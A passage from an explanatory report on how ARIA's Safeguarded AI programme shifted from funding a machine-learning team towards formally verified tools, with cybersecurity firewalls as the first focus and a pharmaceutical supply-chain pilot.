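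Fifteen months later, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning team's part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the abilities that the team was meant to develop. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

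The ARIA thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity, which the 2024 call left out, the initial focus. Ammann gives as reasons that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous and may also make it practical to verify large programs. An earlier US defence research programme had shown that verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, could withstand sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Ammann also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

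This change makes the programme less likely to settle how a specification language compares with handwritten constraints. A firewall must handle any sequence of messages correctly, which is a different problem from planning 24 hours of pumping with a linear model. A verified firewall would be evidence that AI can produce useful proofs at scale, but it would not help much in choosing between STL and a unit commitment model.

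Supply chains are closer to operations research. One ARIA pilot, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now testing its tools with industrial partners. The May 2026 thesis still lists energy and transport as later applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to hold another applications call that year.
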